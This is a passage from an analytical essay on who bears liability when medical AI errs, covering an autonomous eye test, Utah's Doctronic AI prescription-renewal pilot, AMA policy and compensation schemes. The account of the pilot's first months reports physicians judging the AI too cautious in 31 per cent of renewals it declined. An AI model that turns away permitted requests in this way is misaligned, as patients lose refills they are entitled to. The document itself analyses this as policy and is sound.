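Abràmoff has argued that the developer of an autonomous system should be liable for its errors when clinics use it as directed, and his company carries malpractice insurance. In its policy, the AMA has asked the same of all such developers since 2019. The text that Tyroch reprints adds that developers should accept liability "in their agreements with users" as well as through insurance.

The company's promise to accept liability most helps the primary care doctor, who ordered a test they could not check. Its value to the 13 patients whose disease the software missed is less clear. The company has not agreed to compensate everyone who gets a wrong result, so a patient would probably still have to prove that the software was defective or the company was careless. If the patient won, the insurance would make payment more likely.

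The clinic also remains responsible for its staff's work. If staff use the test on someone who already has blurred vision and needs a specialist, or never tell a patient about a referral, the mistake is theirs. With mammogram software, the software and the radiologist both look for the same tumour, so the developer and the radiologist can each blame the other for missing it. With the eye test, the clinic takes the photographs and the software reads them, so it is easier to tell who made a mistake.

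### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

State and federal laws allow only licensed professionals to prescribe. In 2024 Utah created a programme that lets its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy suspend some state rules while a company tests a product. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets Doctronic's AI renew prescriptions for a 12-month period, which can be extended once by up to a year. Despite the word "draft" in the title, the parties signed the agreement in October 2025.

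A patient proves their identity on Doctronic's website and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The AI checks a national pharmacy database for a more recent prescription, then asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and new illnesses. It either sends the pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a Doctronic physician. It may not start a new drug, change the treatment or renew a controlled substance. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can see that the renewal came from an AI.

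The agreement removes the physician's check in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterwards.
3. From then on, they review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month.

Published accounts differ on the details. Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026) put the first threshold at 250 renewals in each class of drug, while Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* described phase two as a check of 10 per cent of cases. The difference matters because the programme covers 191 drugs. If 250 patients renewed one drug each, physicians would see most drugs only once or twice before the advance checks ended. Even if none of the 1,250 patients in the first two phases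 had a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1 in 400.

Medical Economics also reported that the programme excludes pain medicines and drugs that need regular laboratory tests. But the list in the agreement includes the pain medicines ibuprofen and naproxen. It also includes metformin for diabetes and levothyroxine for thyroid disease, and doctors normally order periodic blood tests for patients taking either of these two drugs.

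### Who answers under the Utah agreement

Doctronic did not receive a medical licence. Utah's licensing division instead agreed not to take action over the AI's unlicensed prescribing, as long as the company keeps to the terms. The agreement affects each party differently:

| Party | What the agreement does |
|---|---|
| Doctronic | Makes it "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the system |
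| Physician named on the prescription | Protects them from discipline if lending their name was all they did |
| State AI office and licensing division | Requires Doctronic to cover their losses from claims |
| Patient | Leaves the right to sue intact |

Drug Topics (2026) reported that the new prescription carries the name of a Doctronic physician. Under the agreement, the physician need not have spoken to the patient, and the licensing division will not discipline them for relying on the AI. That is fair to a physician whom nobody expects to review the case, but a patient who sees the name on the bottle may reasonably think that a doctor approved the drug. The waiver does not cover lawsuits, so an injured patient could still argue that a physician should not put their name to a decision they have not checked.

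Doctronic has a malpractice policy that explicitly covers its AI, according to Medical Economics. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the state's medical board, lists changes to the pilot's terms to "clarify liability" but does not describe them.

Utah officials have also described the pilot in the language of augmented intelligence. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, the senator who sponsored the 2024 law said that it ensures automation "supports, rather than replaces, human judgment". That is true of phase one, when a physician approves every renewal, but not of phase three, when at least nine in ten renewals would go to the patient without physician review.

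### What the first months showed

In August 2026, while the pilot was still in phase one, Fierce Healthcare described the results of its first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. If the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved the renewal in 97 per cent of cases. Physicians thought the AI had been too cautious in 31 per cent of the cases it declined to renew and passed on for clinical reasons.

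For every 1,000 requests, the AI would approve 720. The first physician would question about 65 of these, and both physicians would question about 22. In phase three, those 22 prescriptions would go straight to the pharmacy.

The method behind the 97 per cent figure favoured the system. The second physician looked only at cases that the first had questioned, so a second opinion could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If the first physician and the AI made the same mistake, nobody reviewed the case again. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and were checking an answer that the AI had already given, a situation in which clinicians tend to accept errors. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

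Adam Oskowitz, a physician who co-founded Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. This would help patients whom the AI turns away unnecessarily, but the AI would also approve more renewals it should refuse, unless it got better at telling the two apart.

About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that neither the company nor the public had told the office of any serious safety incident. Where its physicians disagreed with the AI, Doctronic had rated the risk as minor to moderate at most. An outside team that tested the system by attacking it found potential vulnerabilities, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. A physician was approving every prescription throughout this period, so these findings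 are weak evidence of how safe the AI would be on its own.

### The doctors' objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state in April to suspend the pilot immediately. In its letter, the board warned that patients who keep renewing a drug without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. It also complained that nobody had consulted it. Its chair, Alan Smith, said members learned of the pilot from the news, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

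The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argued that the pilot already met the standard of care because a physician reviewed every decision. That is a good answer for phase one, but the board was objecting to what the pilot would do after that. The two sides have since set up a joint working group.

The American College of Physicians pointed out that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. A man with diabetes might ask for more metformin, which can be dangerous if his kidneys are failing. He feels well and answers every question honestly, but the blood test that shows the problem is in his doctor's records, not in the pharmacy database. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to make access to such records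 a condition of the pilot, and the presentation to the board lists "improved" requirements on records and continuity of care.

Federal law is another problem, because Utah can waive only its own rules. Doctronic's executives regard the AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. They would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought FDA permission. The Cures Act exemption covers software that advises health care professionals, so it is unlikely to help them in phase three, when the AI would deal directly with patients. LumineticsCore only refers people to a specialist, yet it went through a clinical trial and FDA review first.

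### Bills to license AI

Other legislators want to change the law permanently instead of waiving it. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025 (H.R. 238), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would let AI count as a practitioner who can prescribe a drug if a state authorises it and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorised the technology. The bill does not address who pays when a prescription injures someone. The Cicero Institute, a policy group in Texas, has written a model bill for states called the AI Medical Services Act. Tyroch describes it as creating an "autonomous artificial intelligence provider". ABC News reported that legislators in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services.

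Utah's officials are considering something similar. In one long-term model they presented, the FDA would evaluate an AI's training, and the state would monitor it through a "digital residency" and then enforce professional standards. They also asked the medical board to help evaluate about 40 new pilot proposals. The state already has a second renewal pilot, for mental health drugs. The Utah Department of Commerce justifies it by citing a shortage that leaves up to 500,000 residents without adequate care.

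Licensing AI products could strengthen accountability by giving developers a lot to lose. At present only clinicians can lose a licence over a bad decision. The licence would have to bind the company and require it to carry enough insurance, because software has no money to pay a patient and does not suffer from being struck off.

Tyroch's resolution asked the American Medical Association to write model legislation against independent licences for AI "providers". In June 2026 delegates ordered a study of the subject, according to Henry. In November the association announced a policy that AI cannot be licensed as a physician. Doctors have a financial interest in this policy, but they may still be right about the risks.

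The policy would not stop a pilot like Utah's, because the pilot relies on waived enforcement and needs no licence. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Associated Press that Utah had in effect given a medical licence to something not human, "whether or not we want to call it that". He does not oppose AI prescribing but thinks it should have to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors.

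The AMA's policies on autonomous systems are also in tension. Since 2019 it has wanted developers to be liable for these systems, but since June 2026 it has also wanted physicians to direct their use. In Pierce's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*, Philip Bernard of the Texas Medical Association, whose delegation proposed the June policy, argues that the patient-physician relationship will break down without a human in the loop. But if a physician directs a tool, its developer can blame the physician. The two policies are compatible if "directing" means choosing the tool and the patient, as a doctor does when ordering LumineticsCore, but they conflict if it means being accountable for each result. Doctronic does not meet the June condition in either sense, because the patient starts the process and the original prescriber may never hear about it.

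### Agents with a supervisor in name

AI agents, which carry out a series of steps towards a goal, fall between the mammogram software and the eye test. An agent might read a laboratory result, order a follow-up test and send the patient a message, all under the name of a physician who can stop it but does not approve each step. The AMA's billing codes already class some software of this kind as autonomous.

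Oskowitz told the Associated Press that he expects doctors to hand over routine work, such as ordering tests and analysing results, and so manage thousands more patients each. If a physician has 5,000 patients and an agent takes ten actions a year for each of them, that makes 50,000 actions a year, or about 227 on each of 220 working days. Checking each action for a minute would take nearly four hours a day. Checking each for ten seconds would take 38 minutes, but few physicians could judge an order for a scan that quickly.

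This arrangement seems worse for accountability than either of the others. The eye test's maker accepted liability, but a developer has less reason to do so when it can say that a physician was supervising. Medical boards' guidance makes the physician ultimately responsible for using AI, and outside a programme like Utah's nobody has promised to waive discipline. The physician could therefore answer for thousands of decisions they had no realistic chance to check, and the patient would still not get a proper review.

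In October 2026 the AMA published a governance framework for AI agents (also covered in Gleeson, 2026, *American Medical Association rolls out governance framework for agentic AI solutions*). According to the AMA report in Becker's Hospital Review, the framework's central idea is that AI must earn clinical authority through evidence, and it uses four questions to guide decisions about liability and licensure.

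Requiring an agent to earn its authority is sensible if the requirement applies to each task separately. Good messages about normal results are not evidence that an agent can decide who needs a scan. The agent should also be tested under the amount of supervision it will have in practice, since a trial in which physicians spent a minute on each action would not show what happens when they spend ten seconds. Even with evidence that an agent is good enough to act, a contract or statute still has to establish who pays when it is wrong.

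Under AMA policy, the greater the potential for harm, the earlier in a patient's care a physician should apply their own judgment. An agent could send a flu vaccine reminder without any check. But Utah's list of drugs includes the blood thinner apixaban, and a review after the pharmacy has dispensed it might come too late to prevent a serious bleed.

### Is it better to have one party to blame?

Autonomy makes some disputes simpler. The developer chose the training data and set the confidence threshold at which the software acts, and no clinician changes the result. The developer can measure the software's error rate and insure against liability for errors. It cannot use Cerner's defence in *Lowe*, that doctors and nurses should have prevented the injury. Having to pay for errors would also give the developer a good reason to reduce them.

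But one company rarely controls everything that affects the outcome. Suppose a woman renews her apixaban through Doctronic and forgets to mention that she has started taking ibuprofen, which makes bleeding more likely. If she bleeds, the company can say that she gave the AI incomplete information. A pharmacist might have caught the problem, but otherwise the patient is the only person left to blame. The company may also be unable to pay. Doctronic raised $20 million from investors in October 2025, while the patient's grandmother in *Lowe* sought $50 million for one injury, so compensation depends heavily on how much insurance the company has.

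The stronger objection is that clear liability doesn't make up for an injury that could have been prevented. Suppose an AI wrongly renews 20 prescriptions in every 1,000, each of these would hurt the patient, and a reviewing physician would catch 12. Review then reduces the number of patients hurt from 20 to eight, though those eight may face a long dispute over who was at fault, whereas without review all 20 would know whom to sue. I expect most patients would prefer that a physician review the renewals.

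The comparison changes if the physician would have caught nothing. Doctronic told the state in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, and a doctor who approves a list of refills between appointments may not notice failing kidneys either. The comparison changes again if the patient would not have seen a clinician at all. In 2024 Risa Wolf and colleagues, including Abràmoff, published a randomised trial of the autonomous eye test in 164 young people with diabetes. Everyone offered the test at their diabetes clinic completed an eye examination within six months, compared with 22 per cent of those referred to an eye specialist in the usual way. A specialist might notice glaucoma, which the software does not look for, but most of the patients referred to a specialist did not see one in that time.

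Utah has no such comparison for prescriptions yet. Three months into the pilot, its AI office said it lacked robust evidence of benefit because it had scheduled most measures of patient outcomes for the later phases, when physicians would no longer check each renewal in advance.

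## Is the present division of responsibility fair, and what would replace it?

When a physician reviews a model's advice and following it still harms the patient, the physician is the easiest person to hold responsible. Medical boards make physicians answer for how they use AI, the public tends to blame physicians more than anyone else, and developers' licences leave the final decision to physicians. In October and November 2026 the AMA proposed moving much of this liability to developers and to organisations that require physicians to use AI. That seems fair for faults a physician could not have found, but it is harder to defend for faults the physician was there to catch, and it could leave some injured patients with nobody to sue.

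### Control and knowledge

Philosophers have traditionally held that people deserve blame for an outcome only if they controlled their actions and knew, or could have known, what might result. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle excused people who act under force or in ignorance, but not those whose ignorance is their own fault, through drunkenness or carelessness.

A cardiologist whose software recommends half the usual dose of a blood thinner can still prescribe the full dose, but a hospital can weaken that control by making it harder to reject the advice than to accept it. If it demands a written reason for every rejection and none for an acceptance, a cardiologist with ten minutes per patient will probably accept some doubtful advice. Even a cardiologist who freely chooses the dose has no part in the fault if the hospital's records system sent the software an old kidney result.

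The bigger problem is knowing when the software is wrong. Every cardiologist knows that it sometimes is, but this is little help with any one prescription because it applies equally to all of them. Knowing that the software often fails in patients over 80 would help more, but the cardiologist can learn this only if the developer or the hospital has measured it and passed it on. To know that the software is wrong about a particular patient, the cardiologist needs a visible sign, such as a dose that doesn't fit the weight in the patient's chart.

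A clinician therefore meets both conditions when the error is visible in the chart, and fails the knowledge condition when it is hidden in the model or its data. Some cases fall in between. A cardiologist who never asked whether anyone had tested the software on patients over 80 is partly to blame for not knowing, though the hospital that bought it had a better chance to ask. Even visible errors are easy to miss, as the trials that gave clinicians wrong advice showed.

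Compensation does not have to depend on blame, since strict liability can make a developer pay for harm caused by a defect that it took every care to avoid.

### A gap, a crumple zone and a sink

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody deserves blame. Traditionally, the operator is responsible for misusing a machine and the manufacturer for building it badly. But if a machine's behaviour comes from what it has learned, the manufacturer cannot fully predict it and the operator cannot fully control it. Neither meets the classical conditions for responsibility, so Matthias thought it would be unjust to blame either.

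The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worried that people would blame the wrong person when an automated system failed. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compared the system's human operator to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The operator becomes a "moral crumple zone" by taking the blame, which protects the technology. One of her examples was Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, so the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at an altitude where they had little practice of doing so. They received much of the blame, although automation had helped to create the situation they failed to handle.

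In *Clinicians risk becoming "liability sinks" for artificial intelligence* (2024), Tom Lawton and colleagues argued that if software recommends a treatment and a clinician only approves it, the clinician becomes a "sanity check" on the model but still absorbs the liability for its mistakes. They also feared that clinicians would suffer emotionally after injuries they could hardly have prevented, and would have less chance to talk with patients about what they wanted.

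| Diagnosis | What goes wrong | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility gap | Nobody deserves the blame | Compensate the patient without blaming anyone |
| Moral crumple zone | The nearest person takes blame that others share | Investigate the design and the organisation too |
| Liability sink | The clinician bears the legal consequences | Change who is liable, or change what the clinician does |

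If nobody deserves blame for the injury, as Matthias would argue, moving it from the cardiologist to the developer would just be unfair to the developer instead. If the cardiologist is what Elish calls a crumple zone, taking the blame for an injury that someone else's choices contributed to, an investigation should look for those choices.

Elish's diagnosis seems to fit most medical AI better than Matthias's gap does. A developer may be unable to predict which cases its model will get wrong, but can estimate how many and decide whether to sell the model anyway. A hospital decides how many cases each clinician has to review. Matthias's gap is more plausible for a fault that careful testing would not have revealed.

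How far a clinician becomes a liability sink depends on who pays the damages. An NHS hospital pays them if a doctor it employs is negligent, so the doctor mainly risks a complaint to the General Medical Council and the distress of a legal case. An American physician in private practice can also face higher insurance premiums or, in rare cases, a judgment larger than their insurance covers.

### Knowing exactly when to trust a model

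In a 2025 article in *JAMA Health Forum*, Shefali Patil, Christopher Myers and Yemeng Lu-Myers described a "superhuman dilemma". Patients and the public already expect unusual abilities of physicians, and with AI they also expect them to know exactly when to trust a model and when to override it. A physician may treat a disease that isn't there by trusting the model too much, or miss one it found by trusting it too little. The medical record will later show which choice was right.

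Myers compared this to expecting pilots to design their aircraft while flying it. The article recommended that health care organisations take over some of the work, for example by giving physicians checklists for assessing AI advice, training them with simulated cases and tracking how their decisions turned out.

The experiments support the argument, since clinicians often rejected good advice and accepted bad advice. Almost nobody could therefore meet a legal standard that required perfect judgment about when to trust a model.

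But negligence law requires reasonable care, not perfect judgment. The dilemma comes mostly from hindsight and from jurors who assume that AI is always right. Telling jurors the model's error rate might weaken that assumption, and would be much easier than rewriting liability law.

### Doctors have always relied on tools they cannot inspect

Most physicians couldn't explain how an MRI scanner turns radio signals into an image, but they are still responsible for the decisions they base on that image. In a 2019 article in the *Hastings Center Report*, the philosopher Alex John London noted that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and argued that good evidence of accuracy can matter more than an explanation. On this view, a physician who uses a well-tested model is in a familiar position and needs no special protection.

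This is a good reply to anyone who thinks opacity alone excuses a clinician. It is a weaker defence of the present division of responsibility, because physicians do not usually answer for a laboratory's mistakes. If a laboratory reports the wrong potassium level and a physician reasonably acts on it, the patient's claim is normally against the laboratory. US federal law also requires laboratories to run quality controls and, for many tests, to show regularly that they get the right result on samples sent by an outside body. No such programme exists for most advisory software.

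A blood test also gives the physician one fact to interpret, whereas a model's dose recommendation is already an interpretation. The physician has to decide whether to accept it over their own conclusion, and they have had much less practice at making that decision.

The comparison therefore supports treating a well-validated model like a laboratory. The physician would be responsible for using it on the right patient and noticing an absurd result, and whoever produced the result would be responsible for its accuracy.

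### What the AMA proposed

The AMA published its liability framework on 29 October 2026. Muoio (2026), in *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong*, describes it as building on the association's recent guidance on governing clinical AI. According to Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, it assigns separate responsibilities to physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy the tools. About two weeks later the AMA called for federal and state laws, which Bettelheim reported in more detail. Together with the AMA's earlier policies, they would divide responsibility roughly as follows:

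- Physicians choose and use AI tools appropriately. If they use a tool as intended and it injures a patient, the law should protect them from liability.
- Developers disclose their products' limitations and performance data, carry adequate liability insurance, and answer for harm that their products cause.
- Hospitals, health systems, insurers and technology vendors answer for harmful errors if they required the use of a specific product.

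The rule on required tools dates back to at least 2019, when the AMA wanted liability and incentives aligned for mandatory uses of AI, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AMA updates recommendations for medical AI usage*. Under that year's policy, whoever issues a mandate would bear all applicable liability if the mandate prevents others from reducing the risk, and anyone who enforces a "gag clause", which stops users from disclosing a product's flaws, would be liable for the resulting harm.

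The case for this rule is strong, because a physician who must use a tool has lost much of their control over it. But hospitals can push physicians towards a tool without formally requiring it. A hospital might switch on the dosing software by default, then send cardiologists a monthly table of who follows its advice least often. A law that covered only written mandates would not apply to this kind of pressure.

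### Who the contracts protect

The October framework also targets indemnity clauses in developers' contracts, according to Bruce. These clauses can make a hospital or practice pay for claims against the developer. In an interview with Medical Economics (2026), the lawyer Dan Silverboard said that many contracts include broad disclaimers of liability and require a physician to sign off on the AI's recommendation. He thought a vendor could still be liable if its program was "wholly deficient", for example because the developer trained it on false or biased data.

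Many malpractice policies exclude liability that a physician takes on only by contract. A small practice that agreed to indemnify a developer might therefore have to pay the developer's losses itself, even if its physicians were fully insured for their own negligence.

A three-physician practice may have to accept such terms or do without the product. Legislators could make these clauses unenforceable when they shift the cost of the developer's own mistakes onto the practice. Most US states already restrict similar clauses in construction contracts, where a large contractor might otherwise make a small subcontractor pay for the contractor's negligence.

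### Would the shield leave patients uncompensated?

The AMA would shield physicians who use a product "as intended", but the phrase is ambiguous. If it means using the dosing software for adults with an irregular heartbeat, it would protect a cardiologist who accepted every dose without checking it. If the instructions say that a physician must verify each recommendation, a cardiologist who missed an error could lose protection for not verifying properly. Developers write the instructions, so they could make the protection almost worthless by adding that requirement. A law would have to define reasonable use itself.

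The shield could also reduce compensation. Suppose 100 patients are injured after physicians follow wrong advice. Forty could prove that the physician was negligent, and 20 could prove a claim against the developer. Ten patients are in both groups, so 50 have a good claim. If a broad shield removed every claim against the physicians, only 20 would still have one. The other 30 would need a new or easier claim against the developer or the hospital to be compensated.

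The AMA wants responsibility to fall on developers, and possibly on health systems that require the use of AI, instead of on physicians through malpractice claims. But requiring a developer to have insurance does not make it liable, because the insurer pays only when a patient has a valid claim against the developer. If legislators shielded physicians from liability first and left product liability law as it is, patients would bear much of the cost.

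Shielding physicians from liability when they follow AI advice, but not when they reject it, would also encourage them to accept bad advice. The AMA's brief on state legislation covers both cases, referring to liability for the "use or non-use" of AI. A fairer shield would protect a physician who rejected the advice for a sound reason and recorded that reason.

### Claiming the decision but not the consequences

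The AMA says physicians must direct AI tools and make the final decision. In September 2026, the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society published a list of five enduring responsibilities of physicians. The association holds that physicians' trust, judgment and ethical conduct remain the foundation of care (*Physicians have 5 responsibilities that AI will not replace*, Medical Economics, 2026). At an AMA panel covered by Medical Economics, one speaker said that physicians who use AI are "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes".

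Authority normally comes with responsibility for mistakes, so it is reasonable to ask why physicians should have authority over a decision without being responsible for it. According to Vaidya, the AMA argues that physicians should not have to stand between clinical AI and patient harm, because even with authority over the decision, they do not control much of the technology's development and deployment.

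Bettelheim gives two examples of the problem. A system that sorts patients by urgency can misjudge how ill someone is without the attending doctor knowing. A system can also recommend a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the physician may be unable to verify the information it used.

The first example fully supports the AMA, because the doctor made no decision about the patient's urgency. The second supports it only if the physician could not check. An outdated diagnosis is often visible in the record, and noticing it is part of the judgment over which the AMA wants physicians to keep the final say.

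Physicians who reasonably rely on advice containing a hidden error already have a defence, since they were not negligent. The shield would also protect them from the cost and strain of being sued, and from jurors who judge with hindsight. It would protect physicians who follow good but non-standard advice, whom the traditional rule treats harshly. These benefits justify a narrower law than one that covers every injury from a tool used as intended.

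### What hospitals and device makers want

Hospitals generally want developers to monitor AI systems, while AdvaMed, the device makers' association, wants the FDA to keep its current approach. Bettelheim reports that AdvaMed also opposes monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

Both positions are partly right. A developer that sells to 200 hospitals can spot a rare fault that would look like bad luck at any one of them, but it may never learn what happened to the patients unless the hospitals tell it. Light monitoring makes sense for software that suggests a cream for poison ivy, but not for software that recommends doses of blood thinners. If hospitals leave monitoring to developers and the FDA requires little monitoring, a physician could be the first to discover a fault, after a patient has been hurt.

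Some legislators would protect developers instead of physicians. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would give developers immunity from many civil claims when professionals such as physicians use their AI, if the developers publish specified information about their models. The professionals would stay responsible for their own work. If Congress passed this bill and the states passed the AMA's shield, courts would have to decide which protection applied to a given injury, and a patient could lose the claims against both the developer and the physician.

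Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that the companies that design, train and deploy AI bear responsibility for what it does. That claim goes further than the few appeal decisions on medical software. His other observation, "Different parties are responsible for different cases", is safer.

### How malpractice insurers treat AI

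An ordinary malpractice policy covers a physician's negligence in treating patients, usually even if software contributed to the mistake. But policies differ, and insurers can add exclusions. Ridley reports that Price and colleagues were already advising physicians in 2019 to ask how their malpractice insurer covers AI.

Richard Anderson, the head of The Doctors Company, a large malpractice insurer, said in early 2026 that American medicine is changing faster than the law or physicians can keep up with. Physicians Practice (2026), which quoted him, added that practices are adopting tools faster than they are learning to understand the terms.

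Insurers also advise their customers on contracts. NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, a slide presentation from a malpractice insurance programme for nurses and other health professionals, recommends that buyers use a "buyer's market" to negotiate better terms. It lists indemnification, help with monitoring, adequate insurance for the developer and an agreement that the disclaimers in the developer's terms of use do not apply. These terms match much of what the AMA wants legislators to require, but negotiation helps only buyers with some bargaining power.

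The same slides suggest assessing an AI tool's risk by how likely it is to make an error, whether anyone would have a chance to catch it, how badly it could hurt the patient, and how easily the patient could obtain redress. The last item includes whether federal law blocks the claim and whether the patient's characteristics would make the case attractive to a lawyer. This is a sensible way to predict claims, but a tool that mostly harms people who are unlikely to sue would look safe. Insurance premiums are therefore an imperfect substitute for measuring harm.

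Developers may find insurance harder to buy than physicians do, because one fault can produce many claims at once. One physician's mistake rarely makes another's more likely, but a faulty update can hurt patients in every hospital that installs it. If a fault injured 300 patients with claims worth $500,000 each, the total would be $150 million. A developer with $10 million of cover and no other money could pay less than 7% of that. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policies for US insurers, began offering optional exclusions for generative AI in general business liability policies. Although these are not malpractice policies, the exclusions show why a law that requires "adequate" insurance should specify an amount.

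### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the party that could have avoided an accident most cheaply should bear its cost. That party then has a reason to prevent the next one, and society spends as little as possible on precautions and injuries combined.

Suppose 200 hospitals use the dosing software, which makes 2 million recommendations a year and sometimes relies on an old kidney result. If clinicians spent 20 seconds checking the date of the result each time, this would take about 11,000 hours a year and cost about $1.7 million at $150 an hour. If each hospital spent $10,000 programming its own date check, the total would be $2 million. The developer could make the software reject old results for a one-time cost of perhaps $200,000.

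Who can most easily prevent an error depends on its cause. If one hospital's laboratory system labels its results with the wrong date, that hospital can correct the problem most easily, and the developer may not be able to see it. If the patient mentions that he has lost a lot of weight since his last visit, only the clinician can act on it, with almost no effort.

No single party is therefore the right one to hold liable for every AI error. But the patient shouldn't have to work out whose fault it was before anyone pays. The main alternatives to the present system deal with this in different ways:

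| Scheme | Who gains most from preventing harm | Who pays | Is the patient compensated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe harbour for clinicians | The developer or hospital, if patients can sue them | The developer, the hospital or, failing both, the patient | Only with a good claim against someone else |
| Enterprise liability | The hospital | The hospital or its insurer | Usually only after proving negligence, but there is one party to sue |
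| Strict developer liability | The developer | The developer, as far as its money and insurance allow | After proving a defect and that it caused the injury |
| No-fault fund | Whoever pays into it, if payments rise with injuries | Everyone who pays into it | Without proving fault, but often a smaller amount |

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects clinicians who meet conditions set in advance. Maine tried one in the 1990s, when it let physicians in four specialties defend a malpractice claim by showing that they had followed approved guidelines. Physicians hardly ever used the defence.

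A safe harbor from liability for physicians who follow AI advice could require that the tool had passed independent testing, that the tests had included patients of the same type, and that the physician had checked the main inputs. It would help physicians most where good advice departs from standard care, since they would no longer have a legal reason to reject it. But it does nothing for the patient by itself, so legislators would have to pair it with one of the other schemes.

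### Enterprise liability

Under enterprise liability, the organisation that provides the care, rather than the clinicians themselves, pays for its clinicians' negligence. The US government already does this in the Veterans Affairs health system, where patients sue the government instead of the doctor. The NHS comes close to this model.

A hospital chooses the software, connects it to the records and sets clinicians' workloads, so it can prevent many errors that an individual physician can't. It can usually pay, and it is better placed than a patient to recover part of the cost from a developer. If hospitals paid for every mistake, medical boards could still discipline a careless physician. The scheme would work badly for small private practices, which have no larger organisation behind them. Physicians may also dislike it, since hospitals would have more reason to tell them how to practise.

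Ordinary enterprise liability would not help a patient hurt by a hidden fault in the model if nobody at the hospital had been negligent. Legislators could close that gap by making the hospital liable for the model's errors as if the model were an employee.

### Strict developer liability

The European Union's new directive makes developers strictly liable for defective software. This gives them a reason to prevent errors, which they can often do more cheaply than anyone else. A US state could go further and make developers pay for every injury that wrong advice causes, without requiring proof of a defect.

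The price would depend heavily on how often the software hurts people. If one in 1,000 of the dosing software's recommendations caused an injury costing $200,000, the developer would owe $400 million a year, or $200 per recommendation. If the rate were one in 100,000, it would owe $4 million a year, or $2 per recommendation. A developer could afford the smaller amount, but one facing the larger amount would have to make its software safer or stop selling it.

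But some of the injured would have been hurt without the software too. Making developers pay for all of them could drive useful products off the market, even those that reduce injuries overall. Limiting liability to defects avoids this but brings back the expensive argument about what counts as a defect. Strict liability also does little for a patient if the developer is bankrupt.

### No-fault funds

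A no-fault fund pays injured patients whether or not anyone did anything wrong. The US has had one for vaccines since 1988, financed by a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. It caps compensation for pain and suffering at $250,000. In a 2021 article in the *Milbank Quarterly*, George Maliha and colleagues discussed no-fault systems as one way to handle injuries from medical AI.

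A fund best addresses Matthias's responsibility gap because it can compensate the patient when nobody deserves blame. It could also be quicker and cheaper than a lawsuit. But a fund only for AI injuries would still have to decide whether the software caused the harm. If the cardiologist had planned to prescribe the half dose anyway, the man's stroke might not qualify.

New Zealand largely avoids the argument over whether the doctor or the software was at fault. Its public accident scheme covers injuries caused by medical treatment in general, which by law includes the failure of equipment or tools, and people it covers generally cannot sue for compensation. A patient there has to show only that treatment caused the injury. However, doctors and software makers don't have much financial reason to improve unless the scheme charges more to those that cause more injuries. A US version would also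 need far more money than a levy on AI could raise, because it would cover injuries that had nothing to do with software.

Even a generous compensation scheme cannot pay a patient who never makes a claim. If the software and the radiologist both miss a tumour, the patient may assume that the cancer was simply found late. Agyei's proposed list of responsibilities for clinical AI therefore includes investigating incidents, telling patients what happened and giving them a route to redress. Hospitals could start on the first two without waiting for legislators to choose a scheme.
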